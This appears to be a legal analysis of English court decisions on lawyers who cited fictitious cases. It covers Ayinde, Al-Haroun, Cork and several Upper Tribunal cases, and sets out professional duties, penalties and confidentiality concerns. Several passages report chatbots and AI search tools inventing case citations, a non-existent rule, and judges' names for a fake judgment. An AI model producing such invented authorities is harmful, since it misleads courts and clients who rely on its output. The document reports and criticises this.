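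Mr Al-Haroun accepted responsibility for the citations. He had produced them with publicly available AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and had been completely confident in them. Hussain admitted that he had relied on his client's research without checking it. Hussain's barrister told the Divisional Court that the conduct "could not be worse" and that a client's research was the last thing on which a solicitor should rely. Hussain had already reported himself to the SRA and withdrawn from all litigation.

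Another barrister had seen the documents beforehand and advised against the application, but had not pointed out that any of the citations were fake. The Divisional Court decided not to refer that barrister to the BSB. He had put nothing before the court himself, nobody had kept a note of his advice, and there was a dispute about what it had been.

### Why the Divisional Court did not start contempt proceedings

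The Divisional Court had much better evidence about *Ayinde* than Ritchie had. A footnote in the judiciary's copy of *Ayinde v Haringey Al-Haroun v Qatar* explains that Mr Ayinde had waived legal professional privilege, the rule that keeps communications between clients and their lawyers confidential, so the judges could read the internal emails and notes of calls. Ritchie had reasonably assumed that the paralegal wrote the "cosmetic errors" email, because it came from her. The internal emails proved that she had passed every question to Forey or Amadigwe and done as they told her. The court found her "not at fault in any way".

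The new evidence was mostly damaging to Forey. A week after the hearing before Ritchie, a barrister standing in for her at a County Court told the judge about more non-existent cases, in documents Forey had drafted for the same law centre. That judge accepted assurances from her and her head of chambers and did not report her. On 22 April, while the *Ayinde* matter was still open, she deleted her list of cases on the advice of a senior member of her chambers, so nobody could examine where the five had come from. She now said that she had never kept cases in a box, and did not think she had told Ritchie that she did.

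Forey admitted negligence and, during the hearing, that she had acted unreasonably, but she never admitted acting improperly. She argued that the legal principles were sound and that real authorities supported them, just as a tin with the wrong label may contain the right product. The court replied that this "entirely misses the point". The comparison does not even fit *El Gendi*. The real case Forey said she had meant to cite, *R (Kelly) v Birmingham*, concerned section 188(1), as she came to accept, and so could not have shown that section 188(3) imposes a duty.

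Forey denied throughout that she had used AI tools for legal research. The judges did not believe she had given a coherent explanation. They noticed that the passage on *El Gendi* contained the American spelling "emphasized", although she used the English spelling in her letters, and that the prose was formulaic. They saw two possible explanations. Either she had deliberately included fake citations, which would be a clear contempt of court (deliberate interference with the administration of justice), or she had used AI to compile her list or draft the grounds. In the second case, her denial would also be a contempt, because it would be untruthful and she had made it in a witness statement that she signed as true. The court held that both explanations met the threshold for starting contempt proceedings.

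In May, Green called AI both the most plausible and the most charitable explanation. By June, Forey had signed a statement denying that she used AI, so the explanation was no longer charitable because it implied that her statement was false.

A third possible explanation is that Forey copied from an AI search summary without realising what it was, in which case her denial was wrong but honest. She raised something close to this in a second statement on the evening before the hearing, but her barrister did not argue it directly or produce evidence for it. Her solicitors had searched the internet for the five cases and found them only in Ritchie's judgment and reports of it. That was a weak test, because AI search summaries can change from one search to the next, as they did for *Horleston*. This unresolved possibility does not make the decision on the threshold wrong, because at that stage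 the court asks only whether someone may have committed a contempt. It would have mattered a good deal in any contempt proceedings, where the court must be sure.

The judges decided against starting those proceedings, for five reasons:

1. The summary procedure for contempt was a poor way to settle several disputed facts.
2. Other people might have failed in training Forey, supervising her, approving her to practise and giving her work, and proceedings against her alone could not deal with that.
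3. She had already faced public criticism in a judgment, and her regulator was going to investigate.
4. She was extremely junior, was apparently working beyond her competence, and had difficult circumstances at home and at work.
5. The court's main concern was that lawyers should understand the consequences of using AI for legal research without checking it.

They added that the decision was not a precedent, which warned other lawyers not to expect the same treatment.

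The court referred Forey to the BSB. Ritchie had already done so, and she had also reported herself. The court asked the regulator to examine the false cases in both sets of proceedings, the truthfulness of her accounts, the deleted list and whether it could be recovered, and the supervision she had received. It referred Amadigwe to the SRA. Nobody suspected him of deliberately misleading the court, but he had responded inadequately to the council's clear letter. The judges also wanted the SRA to consider what he had done to satisfy himself that Forey was competent to do the work.

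Hussain's conduct did not reach the threshold for contempt, though he had put far more invented cases before a judge. The court was satisfied that he did not know they were fake. One was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias herself, which the court found striking because an attempt to deceive her with a judgment she had never given "was always going to fail". This is good evidence that he did not know, but it proves little else. Anyone who had tried to look up that judgment would have found the problem, and the court called his failure to check "lamentable". It referred him to the SRA, although he had already referred himself. It accepted that Mr Al-Haroun had not meant to mislead anyone and took no action against him, because its concern was with the lawyers.

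### A case about AI or about professional conduct?

Richard Moorhead, a professor of professional ethics at the University of Exeter, objected to how people were describing *Ayinde*. ICLR's *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025) lists his Lawyer Watch blog post as "This is not an AI case". *Professional conduct and AI*, written by Whittaker for the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes his conclusion that it was "a case of unprofessionalism, of wing it and wangle it". Moorhead thought that lawyers who already ignored rules and deadlines could easily go on to bluff about fake law. He blamed a series of very bad decisions rather than a moment of panic, and thought the lawyers and their working culture explained more than ChatGPT did. Whittaker broadly agrees.

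Green answered by comparing *Ayinde* to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the founding case of the modern law of negligence. Law students know *Donoghue* as the case of the snail in the bottle of ginger beer, although the snail's existence was never proved at trial. Green thought *Ayinde* would likewise be remembered as the AI case, and deserved to be, because the invented cases were exactly what a lawyer who relied on AI would get. He could think of no other explanation that fitted the facts. He reasoned that only a skilled forger could have produced such dull, convincing cases by hand, and that a forger would have had nothing to gain from them because the claim was already strong. Peaker also suspected AI, but when a reader took it for granted, he pointed out that there was no definite finding.

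Moorhead's explanation of why the lawyers were in trouble is the more convincing one. Ritchie made his order without deciding whether Forey had used AI, and the Divisional Court thought she might be in contempt either way. *Al-Haroun* also supports his explanation. The use of AI was admitted there and there were more than three times as many invented cases, yet Hussain, who owned up, was in less danger than Forey after the hearing. Green himself thought the courts might have been gentler if the claimant's lawyers had promptly confessed, apologised and supplied real cases.

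But professional failings alone do not explain why the courts called these hearings within weeks of each other, or why an honest solicitor could sign a statement containing a decision that the judge in his own case had never made. Careless lawyers have always existed, but until recently those who did no research usually ended up with too few cases rather than 18 fictitious ones. Whittaker adds that, carelessness aside, supervisors will not always know whether the people they rely on have used AI.

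Green would go further than the court, which allowed lawyers to use AI for research if they checked the results. He considers even that dangerous, because the results can look so plausible that a lawyer sees no need to check. *Ayinde* supports his worry more than it supports his stricter approach. The law centre trusted a barrister's word as readily as anyone trusts a chatbot's answers, and a rule that someone must look up every citation would have caught the fictitious ones whatever their source. Amadigwe has since introduced such a rule at the law centre.

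### Money and supervision

One line of mitigation that reached beyond the individuals was the shortage of money. Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025) notes that the law centre has minimal public funding, few staff and a great many cases, and that its lawyers for the Divisional Court hearing acted for free. The centre had relied on specialist barristers and had not usually checked their citations. Forey pointed to a lack of textbooks and subscription databases in her chambers. Green expressed some sympathy with lawyers in this position in a companion column, Prospect's *The use of artificial intelligence in courts* (2025). He wrote that commercial databases are exorbitant, that free ones are incomplete and that clients do not want to pay for research, so the temptation to use AI is understandable, even if lawyers should resist it.

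The court accepted that the law centre was an overstretched charity providing an important service, but thought this made professional standards all the more important for its vulnerable clients. Legal aid had also paid for both the solicitor and the barrister. The court treated Forey's lack of access to textbooks and databases as at most marginal mitigation, because she could have looked for her cases on the National Archives' free website or in the library of her Inn of Court, the professional body to which a barrister belongs. This reasoning is convincing for the five cases. Finding the right authority on a difficult point may take an expensive database and several hours, but after 4 February everyone involved knew which five case names to search for.

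The other was supervision. Forey qualified for the Bar in 2021 and began her pupillage, the period of practical training under an experienced barrister, in September 2023. She was still a pupil when she appeared before Ritchie. She said she had little formal supervision in the first six months and none in the second six, when she was very busy with her own cases and nobody checked her written work. The court invited her chambers to attend the hearing. Afterwards the chambers' director disputed her account by email.

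The judges did not decide who was right. They took no further evidence and left the BSB to consider whether her supervisors had followed the rules and whether she was competent for the work chambers gave her. But the question was one of their reasons for not pursuing her alone. 11KBW (2025), the chambers of the barrister who represented the law centre, expects courts to be less forgiving in future of chambers and firms that have not given adequate guidance and training on AI.

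## The duties and the penalties the courts have set out

In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court judges set out the duties of lawyers who use AI and the court's powers over those who breach them. This account of the general law takes up 28 paragraphs, before the facts of the two cases. Most of the law, including the conduct rules, wasted costs orders and contempt of court, existed long before ChatGPT, and the judges explained how it applies to false citations. ICLR has since published the judgment in the Weekly Law Reports as guidance on both the duties and the powers. Other judges now rely on it, including those in the Upper Tribunal and Judge Mullen in the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), the insolvency case in which Pinsent Masons had quoted a rule that does not exist.

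### Who must check, and against what

Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The court gave four examples:

- the government's legislation website, for statutes and rules
- Find Case Law, for judgments
- the Law Reports that ICLR publishes
- databases from reputable legal publishers

The duty to check that cases are real covers advice to clients as well as documents for a court. This matters because a client who drops a good claim over an invented case may never come before a judge who could spot the error.

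In June 2025 the judges justified the duty by saying that freely available chatbots are "not capable of conducting reliable legal research". By 2026 the best models rarely invented statute citations, at least in the Thai test. But the duty does not depend on the error rate. The court compared AI research to the work of a trainee solicitor or a pupil barrister, which a lawyer has to check however good the trainee or pupil is.

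A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same duty. This includes a solicitor who copies from a client, as Hussain did, or files a barrister's draft. According to CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, the High Court warned in that case that any lawyer connected with bogus authorities risks referral or contempt proceedings, whether or not the lawyer took credit or payment.

It is less clear whether a lawyer who merely reads a false citation must speak up. The judges said only that there was "scope for argument" about whether the barrister who advised on the *Al-Haroun* application should have commented on the citations.

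### The conduct rules behind the duty

The court also listed the professional rules that a false citation is likely to break. It took them from the BSB's Handbook for barristers and the SRA's code for solicitors:

| Subject | Barristers | Solicitors |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading the court | Do not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court or anyone else (C3.1, C9.1) | Do not mislead the court or others, including by omission (1.4) |
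| Weak arguments | Do not draft a contention that you do not consider properly arguable (C9.2.b) | Put forward only what is properly arguable (2.4) |
| Competence | Provide a competent standard of work (Core Duty 7, C18) | Provide a competent service (3.2) |
| The court's work | Observe your duty to the court in the administration of justice (Core Duty 1) | Do not waste the court's time (2.6) |
| Relevant law | None listed | Tell the court of cases and statutes you know of that are likely to affect the outcome (2.7) |
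| Character | Act with honesty and integrity (Core Duty 3) and do nothing likely to diminish public trust (Core Duty 5) | None listed |
| Other people's work | None listed | Remain accountable for work that others do for you (3.5) |

As the court summarised them, the barristers' rule against misleading a court requires knowledge or recklessness, but the solicitors' rule does not. The difference matters less than it seems, because a barrister who carelessly cites a fictitious case has still failed to do competent work. The court called the two sets of duties materially similar. The Upper Tribunal later held that the *Ayinde* guidance applies equally to immigration advisers, whose code forbids them to knowingly or recklessly let a court or tribunal be misled.

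### What the people in charge must do

The judges also said that heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators have a duty to take "practical and effective measures" on AI, but did not specify any. The measures are meant to ensure that everyone who provides legal services in England and Wales, whenever and wherever they qualified, understands and complies with their duties to the court. In future hearings about lawyers' conduct, the court will ask whether these leaders fulfilled their duty.

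The BSB published a warning about ChatGPT in October 2023, and the SRA published one in November. The judiciary issued guidance for judges in December, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, followed in January 2024. The Bar Council told its members that even someone who misled a court inadvertently would be "incompetent and grossly negligent". All four documents were available before Forey's grounds reached the court in August 2024. The judges concluded that guidance alone does not solve the problem, and invited the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Council of the Inns of Court to consider urgently what else to do.

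More guidance and more fictitious cases have followed. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* mentions a further guidance document that the BSB issued on 18 May 2026. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Civil Procedure Guidance on AI and “Fake Authorities”* (2026) quotes the editors of Civil Procedure News, a bulletin for litigators, who still had "continuing concerns" in March 2026 despite *Ayinde*.

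*Cork* best illustrates how little a written policy can achieve. Pinsent Masons had an AI policy that warned of hallucinations, made staff "responsible and accountable" for work they produced with AI, and required a qualified person to check any such work done for clients. The junior solicitor who used the firm's AI program apparently checked nothing, despite the program's repeated advice to check against the official text. The supervising senior associate, who had qualified in 2018, told the court that she had not known AI tools could hallucinate. Judge Mullen thought that all three lawyers involved should have been aware of the dangers.

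It would be hard to call that policy an effective measure. Someone opening the rule before the letter went out would have been one.

### Where the Hamid jurisdiction came from

The Hamid jurisdiction began with an immigration case about late paperwork. By 2012 the Administrative Court was receiving a growing number of urgent applications to stop people's removal from the country, often on the day of the flight or the evening before. Many of these people had known for days that they would be removed, and many of the applications had no merit. Yeo recounts in *Last minute judicial reviews* that Sir John Thomas, who then held the post that Dame Victoria Sharp held in 2025, lost patience. If a firm failed to explain on the form why its application was urgent, the court would require the solicitor to attend in public with the firm's senior partner, and would publish the firm's name. It would refer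 those who persisted to the SRA.

The solicitor in *Hamid* itself apologised and apparently was not named. *Hamid, Regina (on The Application of) v Secretary of State*, a digest of the judgment of 30 October 2012, quotes Thomas's hope that no further hearings of this kind would be necessary.

The High Court's *Qazim Tota, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2024) confirms that the court's power over lawyers' conduct extends to every type of case, and gives a defamation claim as one example. The usual procedure begins when a judge who is worried about a lawyer's conduct refers the papers to the judge in charge of these cases. The court then writes to the lawyer with specific questions and asks the lawyer to show cause why it should not consider a referral or a public reprimand. If the answers are poor, the court may write again and then hold a hearing. The hearing in *Tota* took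 place nine months after the first letter, while the hearing in *Ayinde* took place two weeks after the papers were referred. The Upper Tribunal, which has the High Court's powers over lawyers' conduct under a 2007 Act, has its own version of this procedure.

CrimeLine's *Referrals for improper applications*, written for criminal lawyers, complains that under this procedure the court acts as "investigator, prosecutor, jury and executioner". The complaint is partly fair, because the same court can choose which lawyers to summon, question them and criticise them by name in a judgment that stays online whatever a regulator later decides. But "executioner" goes too far, because a regulator decides on professional discipline, and contempt needs separate proceedings with their own safeguards. In *Cork*, Judge Mullen stressed that he was making no final findings of fact, since nobody had cross-examined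 the witnesses and he had no statement from the junior solicitor.

### The powers and their tests

The court listed its powers roughly from the lightest to the heaviest:

| Power | Test | Use against false citations |
|---|---|---|
| Public admonishment | No separate test | Unlikely to be enough alone, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Costs order | No separate test; the court has a general discretion over costs | Depends on the case |
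| Wasted costs order | The lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently; this caused a party unnecessary costs; and an order is just in all the circumstances. The lawyer must first have a reasonable chance to make submissions or attend a hearing | Any lawyer who puts false material forward as genuine is at risk |
| Striking out all or part of a case | No test in the guidance; in *Bandla* the judge relied on abuse of the court's process | Ended *Bandla* |
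| Referral to a regulator | A likely breach of the conduct rules | Likely to be appropriate |
| Contempt proceedings | The lawyer may have known that the material was false, or had no honest belief that it was true, and the court decides that proceedings are appropriate | Up to two years in prison |
| Referral to the police | Reasonable grounds to suspect a serious criminal offence | Extremely rare; perverting the course of justice carries up to life imprisonment |

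A false citation will usually satisfy the first condition for a wasted costs order. The judges agreed with Mr Justice Ritchie that, subject to any explanation, putting false material before a court as genuine is improper, unreasonable and negligent. The remaining questions are what the false citation cost the other side and whether an order would be just. Because the order only compensates for wasted costs, the sums can be small, as they were in *Ayinde*.

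The threshold for referral is even lower, because the court need not find that the lawyer meant harm or that anyone lost money. The High Court referred Forey and Hussain even though they had already reported themselves, whereas the Upper Tribunal decided that it did not need to refer an immigration adviser because he had already reported himself. The High Court's practice seems better where there are particular questions to answer, since a lawyer's own report may leave out the awkward ones.

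Contempt is different because it depends on what the lawyer believed. Any lawyer who cites a case intends the judge to treat it as genuine, but they are in contempt only if they also know it is fake or do not honestly believe it is genuine. Negligence is not enough. The High Court's example of a deception was a 1951 case in which someone tried to recover a gambling debt, which the courts would not enforce, by disguising it as an ordinary debt.

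Not caring whether a cited case exists falls between the carelessness of trusting a chatbot and the dishonesty of inventing a case. Ritchie found that Forey did not care whether her five cases existed when she included them. On the High Court's wording, such a lawyer seems to be at risk of contempt, since someone who does not care whether a case is real can hardly have an honest belief that it is, but the court did not pursue that possibility. An honest belief should be much harder to claim after an opponent's warning, at least for a lawyer who then repeats the citation without looking it up.

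Under rule 81.6 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a court that thinks someone may have committed a contempt must consider starting proceedings itself. In Forey's case, the court found that there may have been a contempt but decided that proceedings were not the right response. If proceedings begin, the court must be sure of guilt, which is the criminal standard of proof. In *Olsen*, a judge reluctantly decided against starting proceedings because he doubted that any court could be sure the litigants knew their case summary was fake.

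### The barrister who went to prison

Bruce Hyman is the only barrister known to have gone to prison over a fake authority, and he did not use AI. In September 2006, while acting for a mother in a dispute over her four-year-old daughter, he sent the girl's father an email that appeared to come from a fathers' rights group. According to the ABA Journal's *Downfall*, the email reported a court case that supported the father's position. The father believed it and presented it in court in Taunton, where Hyman accused him of forgery.

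The Independent's *Lawyer jailed for faking email in child custody case* reports that the father traced the email to an internet shop on Tottenham Court Road in London, where staff remembered a man who had come in to go online and sent security camera stills that showed Hyman. Hyman pleaded guilty in August 2007 to perverting the course of justice. The Bar Standards Board's *Mr Bruce Anthony Hyman* gives the sentence as 12 months in prison, with £3,000 in compensation and £3,745 in prosecution costs. A disciplinary tribunal disbarred him on 10 November 2008.

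Hyman had set a trap for his opponent, which is very different from pasting in a chatbot's answer. The security footage and his guilty plea left no doubt about what he had done. Few AI cases have such conclusive evidence, though a firm's records can be nearly as clear. In *Cork*, they included 59 pages of the junior solicitor's conversations with the AI program.

### How a court chooses

Seven factors are likely to guide the choice of penalty:

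1. the importance of setting and enforcing proper standards
2. how the false material came to be before the court
3. whether the lawyer gave the court and the other parties an immediate, full and truthful explanation
4. what the lawyer did, if anything, to mitigate the damage
5. the time and money the other parties spent, and the court's own resources
6. the effect on the underlying case
7. the overriding objective of civil procedure, which is to deal with cases justly and at proportionate cost

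The court did not rank the factors for choosing a penalty, and they can conflict. The importance of standards favours a severe response even to a small error, while the need to keep costs proportionate favours a quick one. But the court also said that referral to the regulator is likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer cites false authorities, and that admonishment is unlikely to be enough. In practice, referral is therefore the normal starting point, and the factors mostly help a judge decide whether to go further or whether the case is exceptional.

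The third and fourth factors matter most to a lawyer who has just discovered a false citation, because they are the only ones the lawyer can still control. Pinsent Masons handled them badly at first. When Judge Mullen asked where the invented rule came from, the firm replied that the words were a "summary conclusion" and had never been meant as a quotation. He could not accept this, because the firm's first letter had introduced the words with "provides as follows", and the explanation increased his concern. The firm later admitted the use of AI, produced the records, reported itself to the SRA and agreed to pay its former clients' costs of dealing with the court's query.

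Lawyers in *Ayinde* argued that public criticism was punishment enough. The judges accepted that it hurts, but thought it insufficient given the risk to the administration of justice. A Texas court was less strict in *Ex parte Lee*, a July 2023 case that the High Court summarised in an appendix. The judges there decided against issuing a show cause order or reporting the lawyer.

The stricter approach makes good practical sense, although the High Court did not give this reason for it. A judge usually sees only the documents in one case, while a regulator can ask about all of a lawyer's work. Forey, for instance, had cited fictitious cases in at least two sets of proceedings.

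### "The law was right, even if the case was not"

People who have cited fictitious cases often argue that the legal point was correct anyway. Forey compared her citations to mislabelled tins with the right product inside. The former solicitor in *Bandla* and the litigants in *Olsen* made a similar argument. Mrs Harber told the tax tribunal that there must have been other decisions in favour of people like her. The law centre's email to Haringey council suggested that the council's solicitor look for authorities to support the points.

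There is a respectable argument that a fictitious citation is closer to a bad filing error than to a lie, and that courts should reserve their heavier penalties for people who get the law wrong or mean to deceive. A judge has to apply the law as it is, whatever the parties cite. If genuine cases support a proposition, a fictitious one cited beside them has not led the court to the wrong result or deprived the opponent of an argument that should have won. Forey's barrister argued that the errors had made no difference to the outcome, and sometimes that is true. The EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) reported that in the 2026 challenge to a child's prosecution, the prosecutor's record cited a non-existent Court of Appeal case, but the judges said that his explanation did not affect the result.

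The High Court thought the tin argument showed "a worrying lack of insight". It also found it incredible that Forey had "intended" to cite the genuine authorities, if she meant that literally. But it said little about why the argument fails. When a firm of solicitors tried a similar argument, the Upper Tribunal said that the citation matters because a judge uses it to find the authority. A wrong citation wastes the judge's time before anybody can know whether the law behind it is sound.

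The argument has two further problems. First, it is circular. A lawyer cites a case to prove that a proposition is right, so a lawyer who insists that the proposition is right without the case is asking the judge to take their word for it. In *Ayinde*, the lawyer's word was wrong on the point that most needed authority, the supposed duty under section 188(3). Second, the argument ignores the rank of the court that decided the case. The solicitors' firm had presented *Patel*, an Upper Tribunal decision, as a decision of the Court of Appeal. Even if *Patel* had fully supported the firm's point, the false label would have made it appear binding on the tribunal when it was not.

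So the argument fails as a defence to a charge of misconduct, and it is weak against a wasted costs order, because the opponent has to pay for the search either way. It deserves more weight when a court is deciding whether to strike out a claim. Striking out Mr Ayinde's strong claim because of his barrister's citations, for example, would have punished the wrong person. The judge in *Bandla* did strike out the appeal, but that appellant was a former solicitor who was representing himself and had kept the false citations in his documents after the SRA pointed them out.

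### Whether using AI makes a difference

Whether a false citation came from AI makes no difference to liability for most purposes. The High Court said that referral is likely to be appropriate whether the cause was unchecked AI "or otherwise". The Upper Tribunal wrote that it is "neither here nor there" whether ChatGPT or a trainee inserted the citation, because the lawyer in charge had to check it. This is sensible, because a judge may never find out whether AI was used, and a rule requiring proof of it would reward lawyers for giving explanations that nobody could test.

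Judges still ask lawyers whether they used AI. Judge Mullen ordered Pinsent Masons to state whether AI had generated the invented rule or any document in the application, and the Upper Tribunal has asked an immigration firm a similar question. The answer bears on contempt, because a lawyer who trusted a chatbot may honestly have believed the case was real. It also helps the court decide how far to trust everything else the lawyer has filed. After the two letters in *Cork*, Judge Mullen wondered whether he could rely on the evidence supporting the application, and called a hearing to find out. An untruthful denial in a signed statement may itself be a contempt, so lawyers who answer falsely are worse off than those who admit to carelessness.

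Using AI can be misconduct even when every citation is genuine. The Upper Tribunal held that a lawyer who puts confidential documents into a public tool such as ChatGPT breaches the client's confidentiality and waives legal privilege. The breach may justify a referral to the regulator, and the lawyer should in any event report it to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Civil Procedure News described this as probably the first judgment to raise the concern, and suggested that expert witnesses could make the same mistake.

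The tribunal reasoned that such a tool places the information "on the internet in the public domain". That description is doubtful, because a company that stores a letter on its servers has not published it. The conclusion about confidentiality is sounder, since sending a client's letter to an outsider who has not agreed to keep it secret can be a breach even if nobody else reads it.

The tribunal recommended closed tools for tasks such as summarising, and gave Microsoft Copilot as an example. But a tool that keeps information confidential can still produce fictitious cases. The High Court's appendix includes a Canadian property dispute in which the applicants listed ten decisions, nine of which did not exist, and gave their source as a "Conversation with Copilot".

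The Upper Tribunal also distinguished specialist legal software, which it praised, from "non-specialist AI", whose output lawyers must check rigorously. Lawyers would be unwise to check specialist tools less carefully, because the duty the High Court set out applies to anyone who uses AI for legal research, and the tool that produced the fictitious insolvency rule in *Cork* was being piloted by a large law firm for its own staff.

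## Supervision and false citations in the immigration tribunal

The Upper Tribunal's Immigration and Asylum Chamber has its own line of decisions on false citations because it handles so much immigration litigation. It hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal and judicial reviews of immigration decisions, which would otherwise go to the Administrative Court. The government's guide, *Apply for a judicial review in an immigration or asylum case*, lists the exceptions that go to the Administrative Court, including challenges to the immigration rules themselves, to detention and to refusals of British citizenship.

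The Hamid jurisdiction began with an immigration case, and the Upper Tribunal has used it for many years. The tribunal reported decisions on it in 2018 and 2019, well before the first fictitious authorities from chatbots appeared. Its judges say strictness is particularly important in immigration cases because clients can be especially vulnerable and often cannot afford the extra costs of a lawyer's errors.

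### A barrister who went back to ChatGPT over lunch

In March 2025 Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman, a barrister, drafted grounds of appeal for a client known as MS. He argued that the decision against MS had put too much weight on delay, and cited *Y (China)* [2010] EWCA Civ 116. That case does not exist, and the citation belongs to *YH (Iraq)*, a Court of Appeal decision that is not about delay.

A First-tier judge nevertheless gave permission to appeal, partly on the delay ground. In *MS (Bangladesh)*, the Upper Tribunal first wrote that the invented case "may have swayed" that judge, but elsewhere found that it had contributed to the grant of permission. The mistake was similar to, but less serious than, the one in the Georgia divorce order, where a trial court relied on two fictitious cases. Permission only allows an appeal to go ahead, so the mistake created no precedent, but it prolonged a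 case that might otherwise have ended there.

When the appeal came before a panel on 20 June 2025, Judge Blundell asked Rahman to take him to the relevant paragraph of *Y (China)*. Rahman said he did not want to rely on *YH (Iraq)*. He said he had meant a High Court case called *WJ*, but he could find nothing in it on the point. He then suggested *Bensaid v UK*, a 2001 decision of the European Court of Human Rights, but had to accept that it was unlikely to have discussed a British statute of 2004. The judges gave him a copy of *Ayinde*, decided two weeks earlier, and asked him to consider his position over lunch.

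He used the break to ask ChatGPT. When he came back, he told the panel the citation was correct and named three Court of Appeal judges who had supposedly decided the case. The panel gave him four days to produce the judgment or explain himself. During the next case, he handed the clerk nine stapled pages, which he later admitted making with ChatGPT. They referred to *Y (China)* under the citation for *YH (Iraq)* and did not mention *JT (Cameroon)*, the key genuine case on delay.

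On 24 June Rahman wrote that he had meant *YH (Iraq)* and had got the name wrong. He blamed illness. A month later, before Mr Justice Dove and Judge Lindsley, he admitted using ChatGPT for both the grounds and the nine pages, and accepted that *Y (China)* was fake. He also argued that he was a victim because ChatGPT had misled him.

The two judges referred him to the BSB. The tribunal had already done so in January 2025, over concerns about his basic competence and conducting litigation without a licence. The judges held that a barrister who is too ill to work must refuse the case or tell the tribunal, and they found his letter of 24 June dishonest. But they decided against contempt proceedings or a report to the police because they found that he had not known ChatGPT could invent authorities.

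That finding is easier to accept for March than for the afternoon of 20 June. By then Rahman had a copy of *Ayinde*, which explains near the beginning that such tools may cite sources that do not exist. The judges thought he probably did not understand this until he had read *Ayinde* and attended some training, but they did not say when he read it. They also found that he had "directly attempted to mislead the Tribunal", which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that he had not deliberately put false material before it. The referral was right either way, because he had checked nothing and then gave a false explanation.

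### The rise in late 2025

By November 2025 the Upper Tribunal was reporting "a considerable increase" in fictitious authorities since the middle of the year, in both appeals and judicial reviews. The increase came despite wide publicity for *Ayinde* and new guidance from the Law Society. In October, for instance, a judge found that another immigration barrister, Chowdhury Rahman, had relied heavily on ChatGPT and similar tools and had cited "entirely fictitious" cases, according to *Barrister risks disciplinary action over citing ‘entirely fictitious’ AI-generated cases* (Robbie, 2025).

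The judges gave no figures, and better detection may explain some of the increase. Muhammad Rahman's grounds were dated 14 March and the grounds containing *Horleston* were dated 17 March, both before *Ayinde*, but the Upper Tribunal did not query them until June and September. By then immigration judges had good reason to look up unfamiliar cases. Better detection cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Ms Munir's solicitors filed their false citations on 26 June, 20 days after the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde*.

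### The adviser who could not explain *Horleston*

Judges Lindsley, Keith and Blundell decided *UK* and *Munir* together on 17 November 2025, although the neutral citation is dated 2026. "UK" is the anonymous appellant in the first case, whose adviser was Tahir Mohammed of TMF Immigration Lawyers, a practising solicitor who was also accredited with the IAA. Mohammed's grounds of appeal cited *Horleston v SSHD* [2007] EWCA Civ 654 on whether a person's home country could protect them adequately. The case is fictitious, and its citation belongs to *South Tyneside Metropolitan Borough Council v Anderson*, which concerned equal pay for female support staff.

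The tribunal ordered Mohammed's firm to explain this and to state whether anyone had used a tool such as ChatGPT to draft the grounds. He replied the same day, blaming human error and a failure to double-check, and denied "unequivocally" that AI had played any part in the drafting. About three weeks later, on 10 October, he wrote that he had searched his browsing history without finding the source and could not dismiss AI "as there is no other explanation". At the hearing on 15 October, he said his best guess was that he had clicked on Google's "AI Mode" by accident.

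The judges' experiment with Google's AI makes that guess plausible. When they asked about *Horleston*, it named several different panels, much as ChatGPT had given Rahman a convincing panel for *Y (China)*. But the judges already had the case name when they asked, so they established only that Google's AI will add detail to a fictitious case, not that it gave Mohammed the case.

The judges told him at the start of the hearing that they would not refer him, because he had reported himself to the IAA and the SRA the day before. They would otherwise have done so. He had complained that the IAA gave advisers no specific guidance on AI, and the judges suggested that, if he was right, it might consider providing some.

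Mohammed's firm has since forbidden its staff to use any AI tool for work and promised to check cases on BAILII, which would have been enough to catch *Horleston*. The ban will be difficult to follow while ordinary search engines include AI answers.

### Confidential letters and "open-source" tools

Mohammed also told the judges that he had uploaded Home Office decision letters to ChatGPT to summarise them for clients, and had pasted in his own draft emails to improve them. In response, the tribunal warned about confidentiality and legal privilege, describing ChatGPT as an "open-source" tool.

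"Open-source" is the wrong term. It describes software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, and has nothing to do with where a user's documents go. A firm can run an open-source model on its own computers without sending a client's letter to anybody, while ChatGPT is a commercial service run by OpenAI. Whittaker makes a gentler version of this criticism in *AI and privilege*, pointing out that the tribunal did not refer to the official guidance for judges, which uses the term "public AI chatbot". Under that guidance, judges should treat anything they enter into such a chatbot as published to all the world, which is a sensible precaution.

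Gatehouse Chambers doubts that clients could easily show a loss from such a breach, since the data presumably sits on a server whose operators have little interest in it. Nobody claimed privilege over the letters in *UK*, so the judges did not hear opposing arguments on the point. A court deciding whether a real client has lost privilege may well want to examine the question more closely.

### Four citations and a missing record

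Fiza Munir, a Pakistani student, wanted to stay in the United Kingdom under the Graduate Route, a visa for people who have finished their degrees. The Home Office refused, and City Law Practice applied for judicial review on her behalf with twenty single-spaced pages of grounds. Judge Blundell refused permission in August 2025. The Home Office had complained that the grounds contained misleading statements, but the judge was troubled by the four citations below.

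| Case as cited | What Judge Blundell found | Case the firm later said it meant |
|---|---|---|
| *Dzineku-Liggison* [2020] EWHC 3386 | His own Upper Tribunal decision of that name, which did not contain the ruling claimed | *Dzineku-Liggison* [2020] UKUT 222 (IAC) |
| *Patel (mandatory refusal – fairness)* [2011] EWCA Civ 811 | No such case, and none of that name supporting the point | *Patel (revocation of sponsor licence: fairness)* [2011] UKUT 211 (IAC) |
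| *Muhandiramge* [2010] EWHC 2568 (Admin) | An Upper Tribunal decision of that name on a different subject | *Muhandiramge* [2015] UKUT 675 (IAC) |
| *OE (Nigeria)* [2010] UKUT 35 (IAC) | No such case, and no decision with that number | *E-A (Nigeria)* [2011] UKUT 315 |

Even on the firm's explanation, three of the four were Upper Tribunal decisions that the grounds had attributed to a higher court. Nobody had signed the grounds, so Judge Blundell first ordered the firm to identify who wrote them.

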